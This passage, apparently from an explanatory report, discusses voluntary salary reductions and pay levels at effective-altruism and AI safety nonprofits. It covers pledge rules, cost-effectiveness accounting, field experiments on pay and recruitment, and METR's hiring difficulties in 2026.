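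Timing also mattered. In December 2025 Kaufman expected staff at the AI company Anthropic to start giving away large sums within a few years. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, used the example of a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If someone with $200,000 to add gives it all now, instead of half in each year, this year's funding rises by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. The $100,000 moved forward would have raised next year's funding by only 1%. A donor can bring gifts forward by drawing on savings, which is how the couple reached 81%, but someone taking a pay cut can't give up more than this year's salary.

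*Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) extends the argument to lobbying groups, which many foundations can't easily fund and whose donors get no tax deduction. The research nonprofit FAR.AI and the training programme MATS each raised at least $30 million in 2025, while the biggest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying. Commenters replied that the largest funder had made more policy grants than the post counted, and that several advocacy charities whose donors do get a tax deduction were also short of money. Even so, someone at a well-funded AI safety research group has good reason to doubt that taking a pay cut there is the best use of their money.

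### How to arrange a cut

An employee who still wants to take less can avoid most of the trouble by settling a few things first:

1. Confirm that the employer would really pay the full salary. It may have agreed to a figure that it can't fund, or it may later find that it could hire someone cheaper. A budget that includes the full salary is better evidence than a manager's word, especially for a large cut.
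2. Record the full salary and the reduction in writing. Without a record, the employee has nothing like a donation receipt to show a lender, a journalist or a future employer.
3. Make the cut reversible, but only for future pay. If the employee could already have collected the money, the tax authority may treat it as income.
4. Set a date on which the full salary returns unless the employee renews the cut.
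5. Check minimum-pay and visa rules. Employees generally can't waive the minimum wage, and salaried US staff usually have to earn more than that to be exempt from overtime. A work visa may require a higher salary still, even if the worker would accept less.
6. Ask Giving What We Can whether the cut counts, if the employee has taken its pledge.

Taking a lower-paid job doesn't reduce what someone has pledged, according to Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* Adams explains in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* that a voluntary pay cut can count towards the pledge under two conditions. The employee must believe the money does at least as much good at their employer as it would if they took it as pay and donated it elsewhere, after allowing for tax. They must also have been due to receive the money in their current job and be able to start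 receiving it again at any time.

Someone whose contract lists $100,000 but who tells the employer to pay only $90,000 can meet the second condition. Someone who is confident they could negotiate $100,000 but has never asked does not meet it. This was guidance from staff, not a formal ruling, so an unusual arrangement is worth checking. The pledge covers a lifetime, and a person on a very low salary can also give less for now and make it up later. According to *Beyond the dichotomy*, a handful of Giving What We Can's own staff keep the 10% pledge and also give up large parts of their salary.

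### What can go wrong

A voluntary pay cut makes raises confusing. In one of Kaufman's examples, an employer would pay $100,000 and the employee takes $75,000. The employee later argues that the job is worth $120,000, of which they would take $90,000. They are negotiating for $15,000 more when they could get $25,000 more by ending the cut. The simplest solution is to negotiate the full salary first and decide separately how much of it to take.

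A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post worried that employees might use pay cuts to bargain less openly. An employee who fears dismissal might offer a bigger cut, and one who doesn't get a raise might shrink the cut by the same amount, which would annoy the manager. Kaufman also thought that people who know they cost their employer little might expect less of themselves. That would be a mistake, because they still take up a manager's time and a position that someone better could fill.

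Asking to return to full pay can also be awkward. An employee may want to because they have lost confidence in the organisation, and the request could look disloyal. An expiry date on the cut helps, because full pay then resumes unless the employee renews the cut.

Pressure on colleagues is harder to prevent. If funders start treating voluntary pay cuts as a sign that staff believe in the organisation, managers will have a reason to encourage them. Kaufman didn't want these cuts to become a norm, and he was especially concerned about junior employees and people with little savings. He and his wife had about $1 million beyond what they would need to pay off their house, so his 75% cut is a poor guide for someone with six months of expenses saved.

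Published salary ranges could add to the pressure. A reader of *Voluntary Salary Reduction* asked whether a cut might force a Massachusetts employer to advertise a lower minimum to new applicants. Kaufman thought SecureBio was too small for the state's pay transparency law to apply, and that a slightly wider range would do no harm anyway. The second point is plausible for a 10% cut, but a range that had to include his later 75% cut would be almost useless to applicants.

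People who take a cut also get less recognition. Another reader, who had taken reduced pay for several years and lived partly on savings, was puzzled that so few others did the same. This reader suspected that people exaggerate the drawbacks of a pay cut because a donation brings a receipt and some social credit, while a lower salary can feel like a loss of status. Someone replied that these benefits of donating are real and shouldn't be dismissed.

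### Counting forgone pay as a donation

Low pay also makes a charity look cheaper than it is. In 2026 an EA Forum writer proposed that charities count forgone pay as a donation when they estimate their cost-effectiveness. Suppose a charity saves one life with €3,000 from donors, and its staff accept €100 less for that work than companies would pay them. The writer credited the staff with 3% of the result, or €100 out of €3,000. A commenter corrected the total to €3,100, the true cost of saving the life, because donations would have come to that much if the staff had taken the €100 and donated it back.

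The difference can be much bigger at a new charity. Another commenter described organisations with budgets of $300,000–500,000 whose two founders each take $30,000–40,000 instead of $80,000–100,000. That saves $80,000–140,000 and lowers reported costs by roughly 25%, making results per dollar look about a third better. A founder had told the proposal's writer that their charity looked less cost-effective than a competitor for this reason. The commenter wanted evaluators to use a standard market salary for each role, whatever the founders pay themselves.

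If the founders will keep working for $35,000 whatever happens, donors can use the lower cost to estimate what another donation will buy. The higher cost matters more when the charity plans to hire people who will want full pay, or when the founders could do more good in another job.

Several commenters objected to dividing credit between donors and staff at all. If a charity would close without its donor and also without its underpaid founder, each made the whole result possible, so their claims to credit add up to 200%. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this double counting by dividing credit into shares that add up to 100%. But a donor choosing between charities still needs to know what would happen without the donation.

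Forgone pay is also hard to measure, because it depends on how a person's career would otherwise have gone. Someone who earns $100,000 and has a $300,000 offer is giving up $200,000 by the simplest count. Kaufman (2023) points out in *Accounting for Foregone Pay* that they might be earning twice that offer if they had spent their whole career at companies, or might have failed to win promotion or left for more enjoyable work anyway. His own $61,000 is easy to count because SecureBio had agreed to pay it. He can only guess at the income he gave up by leaving Google, and the guess gets less reliable each year.

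The proposal's writer would ideally have charities offer market salaries and let staff decide how much to give back. One commenter expected staff to keep more money under that system, just as fewer people become organ donors when they have to opt in. Another, who donates to charities himself, thought the system would be bad marketing, because a fund with 5% overheads and an unpaid manager sounds better than one with 7.31% overheads and 2.31% donated back. Low pay also reassured him that staff believed in the work.

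He also raised a concern about privacy, since donors could check the figures only if charities published what their staff gave up. The writer suggested publishing one total for the whole organisation. But at a charity with two founders and no other staff, each founder could work out the other's share by subtracting their own from the total, and outsiders could make a good guess.

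## What pay does to who applies, who stays and how they work

Some donors take low pay as a sign that staff believe in the work. Employers can also keep salaries moderate so that people who mainly want money don't apply, but they then risk losing able and committed people who can't afford the job or have much better offers.

### The case for moderate salaries

Ozden (2022), in *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, argued that high pay might gradually change an organisation by changing who applies. A higher salary attracts more applicants who care about pay, so the typical applicant is less altruistic. Some of the most altruistic people may also stay away, because a well-paid job will probably attract someone good without them. Ozden doubted that interviews could correct for this, since it is hard to tell someone who rates 7 out of 10 for altruism from someone who rates 8.

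Such small differences would matter because most jobs at a small nonprofit involve judgement. A researcher who cares less about doing the most good may pick the most interesting questions, and an operations manager who cares less may hire people who are the same. Ozden once saw two people with different values disrupt the work of ten and almost drive out some of the best staff. Highly paid staff might therefore help an organisation move faster but in a worse direction. He conceded that people who expect a catastrophe soon might accept that risk.

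Ozden had lived on about £800 a month for two and a half years while working for protest groups, but he wanted pay to cover the needs of staff and their dependants. He objected only to routinely paying salaries above $150,000, or above 120% of what a company would pay.

The weakest step in Ozden's sketch is comparing the median applicant at each salary, because employers try to hire the strongest applicants. If the extra applicants drawn by higher pay include some who are more capable and equally committed, the people hired may be no less altruistic than before.

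### Whether accepting less shows commitment

Stefan Schubert, who has studied the psychology of effective altruism, replied that Ozden was treating willingness to accept lower pay as if it were mission alignment. In research led by Lucius Caviola, Schubert and others had measured two traits in the general public: willingness to give up resources for other people, including distant strangers, and willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. The correlation between them was only about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the more generous half has a 58% chance of being in the more effectiveness-minded half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

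Another commenter thought people could not conclude much from this number. A correlation of 0.24 is fairly large by the standards of personality research. The researchers had also chosen their survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in EA, which could have pushed the correlation in either direction. A different measure of impartial altruism had a correlation of 0.39 with the effectiveness trait, and using it would raise the 58% to 63%.

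Even 63% would make a poor hiring test. Accepting low pay is probably a worse measure of generosity than a questionnaire, because it also depends on whether someone has savings, children or a partner with a good salary.

Ozden agreed that he had conflated the two ideas. He still doubted that many people without EA views would choose a job in AI safety or wild animal welfare over one in a field such as climate change at similar pay. Schubert had the impression that a fair number of applicants knew EA only superficially. He thought a moderate salary wouldn't deter many of them, because they would otherwise work at ordinary nonprofits. He preferred to assess directly whether applicants were open to changing causes and could resist reasoning their way to convenient conclusions.

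Applicants can learn what to say about such things, and one commenter expected this to get easier as EA ideas spread. Giving up $30,000 a year is harder to fake, so employers can reasonably treat a voluntary cut as some evidence of commitment, at least when they know the person's circumstances. The difficulty of faking a cut is a weaker reason to keep a whole salary band low, because a low band also turns away committed people with high expenses.

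Schubert's *Remuneration in effective altruism* (2022) concludes that pay should on average be substantial, with extra for jobs that do unusually large amounts of good. One reader found it odd that a very capable altruist would turn down valuable work for want of $150,000. Someone else replied that the altruist might want the money to donate it. The first reader also suspected that a higher salary at one EA organisation might only draw good candidates away from another. Schubert acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal and asked economists to collect better evidence.

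### Evidence from field experiments

Economists have tested similar questions during real recruitment drives for public-service jobs in Zambia, Mexico and Uganda.

The Zambian government was hiring for the new position of community health assistant. Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the recruitment posters between districts in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* Some posters emphasised career prospects and others serving the community. The pay was the same, and everyone later learned about the same career prospects, so differences in performance came from who had joined.

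The career posters attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, as Ozden would have predicted. But this was true only among the less talented applicants, most of whom weren't hired. The people hired through the career posters were more talented than those hired through the community posters, and just as prosocial. They made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition was 25% lower in the areas they served.

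In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly varied the monthly salary offered to prospective community development agents in Mexico, with some sites offering 3,750 pesos and others 5,000. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQs and stronger motivation for public service, and raised the share who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. The study did not measure how well the people hired did the job.

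*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports a result from Uganda that is closer to what Ozden feared. The development organisation BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, whose earnings would vary, and people in different villages heard a low, medium or high estimate of what a promoter could earn. The higher estimates attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies. However, people also took them as a sign that the job did less for the community, and strongly prosocial people, who tended to stay longer and perform better once hired, became less likely to apply.

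The Ugandan job was new to the villages, so people used the pay to guess what it involved. Applicants to an EA nonprofit have less to guess because they can usually read about its work, but some still draw conclusions from the salary. One Forum user said that if they saw a very well-paid EA job, they would think someone else was bound to take it, and would prefer a newer organisation that couldn't pay as much.

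These were local jobs that paid a small fraction of an EA salary, and the Zambian study varied career prospects instead of pay. The results are evidence against the idea that better rewards must attract less committed staff. They are weaker evidence on Ozden's worry about judgement, because home visits and children's weights are much easier to measure than whether a researcher chose the right question.

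### What a raise buys

In a 2021 exchange, someone who hired for 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the talent pool by perhaps 10%. Doubling the wage bill to get 10% more labour would make the added spending about a tenth as cost-effective as the average. In their experience, salary was a key reason for choosing 80,000 Hours over another organisation in probably fewer than 20% of cases.

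A critic replied that staff who care so little about money would donate most of a raise. If they gave 75% of it to equally good uses, the real cost would be only 25 cents per dollar. The raise would then be four-tenths as cost-effective as average spending, because it would buy 10% more labour for a quarter of the price. It would be worthwhile only if the employer's next-best use of money did less than four-tenths as much good as its average dollar.

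Tax makes 75% hard to reach. A US employee on $150,000 who donated every after-tax dollar of a small raise would return between about 61% and 77% of what the raise cost the employer. The critic also didn't expect people to give that much. Few software engineers and consultants in EA donated more than half their income, which suggested that they cared about money as other people do and that better pay would attract more of them.

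The person from 80,000 Hours then worked through an example. Ten staff each earn $100,000 a year and do $1 million of good, so the average dollar buys $10 of good. A raise for everyone attracts one more person, who earns the new salary. The table covers the cases they discussed and adds one with a 50% raise.

| Raise for everyone | Extra cost | Extra good | Good per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
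| 20% | $320,000 | $1 million | $3.13 |
| 50% | $650,000 | $1 million | $1.54 |
| 82% | $1 million | $1 million | $1.00 |
| 100% | $1.2 million | $1 million | $0.83 |

They agreed that a 20% raise would be worth it if it attracted an eleventh person, but doubted that it would at 80,000 Hours. They would also stop raising pay well before the break-even point, because salaries are hard to lower again, the money may have better uses, and high charity pay puts off the public. One donor later said that a salary of $227,461 for the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer did not inspire him to give. Another Forum user thought a company would pay someone in that job at least twice as much.

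The answer depends heavily on how many people a raise attracts. In the Mexican experiment, a 1% higher wage attracted roughly 2% more workers. At that rate, a 5% raise would attract the eleventh person for an extra $155,000, and each extra dollar would produce about $6.45 of good. But some of the people one employer gains would have worked for another. If that employer is an equally good nonprofit, most of the gain disappears.

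The main complaint in *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* is that nonprofits bid up salaries for people who would work for one of them anyway. If two nonprofits bid a researcher's salary up from $80,000 to $150,000, and the researcher would do equally good work at either, donors pay $70,000 more for the same work. Newer organisations and poorer causes also find it harder to compete. The post's example was an office manager's job in New York at $85,000–100,000, when such jobs typically paid about $55,000. A commenter replied that Google paid office managers about $85,000, and that this job meant setting up a new office without a big local team.

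When employers bid against each other for staff, the bidding does some good if it moves people to the jobs where they are most useful or brings them in from companies. The post proposed that EA employers agree on a salary formula to avoid wasteful bidding. A lawyer warned in the comments that US courts would very likely treat such an agreement as illegal price-fixing, whether or not it had harmed anyone. A funder that capped salaries at the organisations it supports might run less legal risk.

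Much of the money spent on a raise goes to people who had already accepted the old salary. If the employer could pay only the eleventh person $200,000, each extra dollar would produce $5 of good instead of 83 cents. But colleagues may resent this or ask for the same. In a 2017 survey of EA leaders, about a third of respondents worried that paying a new hire more would mean raising everyone else's salary.

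One commenter explained the employer's choice using a job that could pay €100, €200, €300 or €400. Nobody would take it for €100. The best candidate would produce 100 units of good at €200, 200 at €300 and 210 at €400. Since the third €100 adds 100 units and the fourth adds only ten, the charity should offer €300, whatever companies pay for similar work, as long as €100 spent elsewhere would produce between 10 and about 67 units. If it would produce more, the charity would do better to leave the job unfilled and spend the €300 elsewhere.

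Higher pay might also help existing staff work better, by letting them pay for things that save time or worry less about money. In the 2021 exchange, the critic who favoured raises expected doubling pay to increase productivity by only a single-digit percentage and wellbeing by a small amount, and thought the effects on recruitment and retention would matter more.

### Who can afford to stay

Keeping someone can be worth as much as hiring someone. Suppose a departure in the ten-person example would leave a job empty for six months. A 20% raise that prevents the departure costs $250,000 more that year, including the salary the employer would have saved during the vacancy, and preserves $500,000 worth of good. That is $2 of good per extra dollar, not counting the avoided cost of finding and training a replacement.

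Nobody seems to have published data on how often people leave EA or AI safety nonprofits because of pay. In AIM's 2026 survey, nearly half the staff relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. That is evidence of financial strain among people who had stayed, but it doesn't show how many had left.

Low pay is likely to be hardest on experienced people. They usually have better offers elsewhere, and more of them have children, ageing parents or a mortgage. A newcomer may also get more from the status and companionship of an EA job, while an older colleague may care more about parental leave and flexible hours. In a 2018 survey, EA leaders said they were short of people with experience in government, policy, AI, operations and management. Meanwhile, strong young candidates were struggling to find EA jobs, and one recent graduate from a top university had made more than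 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months.

An employer can respond to that imbalance without matching company salaries. A Forum writer imagined a candidate who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company. An offer of $100,000 would still pay $50,000 less than the company job, but it might win over someone undecided between the two. The writer was much less sure what to recommend for someone who could earn $1 million.

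Family money also affects who can accept a low salary for long. Someone supporting their parents needs a larger rainy-day fund than someone whose parents are wealthy. Savings matter more where grants may end suddenly, as many did after FTX collapsed. One Forum user wanted higher pay when funding was uncertain, because they might later have to live on savings or pay for a change of career. Higher pay helps staff save, but it also makes the employer's money run out sooner, which makes their jobs less secure.

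Some EA Forum users thought that opening jobs to people with less money was a poor reason to raise salaries. They argued that EA pay is already high by world standards, that many qualified people who want these jobs can't get one, and that lower salaries would leave money for more jobs. A $1 million payroll covers ten people at $100,000 or twelve at $80,000. Another commenter argued that a charity should spend its money on its beneficiaries, and that widening access to its jobs may not be the best way to help them.

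This argument is strongest for junior jobs with hundreds of good applicants. An extra junior post does little for an organisation that lacks an experienced manager, so employers have a better case for raising pay in the roles they struggle to fill than for raising everyone's pay.

### Hiring at METR in 2026

In August 2026, METR had 35 staff and offered researchers up to about $503,000, but it was still short of people. According to 金融界, its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally grow many times larger, but couldn't find enough people. Its president, Chris Painter, thought clear regulation of AI might persuade more company employees to join, even without shares.

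Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team that month and decided to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that the public can't see what is happening inside AI companies and that he wanted to show independent checks are possible. He doesn't mention pay. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research after also raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

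Public explanations like these are weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, since few people would announce that a good salary had made the move possible. A high salary may be necessary to hire someone with a family in the Bay Area, even if it isn't why they want the job. If few people have the skills, raising pay again will mostly move them between employers until more people have trained. Even hiring someone from an AI company adds less than it seems to if they were already doing useful safety work there.

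A METR researcher who voluntarily gives up $100,000 doesn't lower the salary it advertises, so the cut shouldn't put off applicants. But Barnes said METR could already raise the money it needed, so the $100,000 would probably do little for METR's own work and mainly free up its donors' money for their next-best grants.
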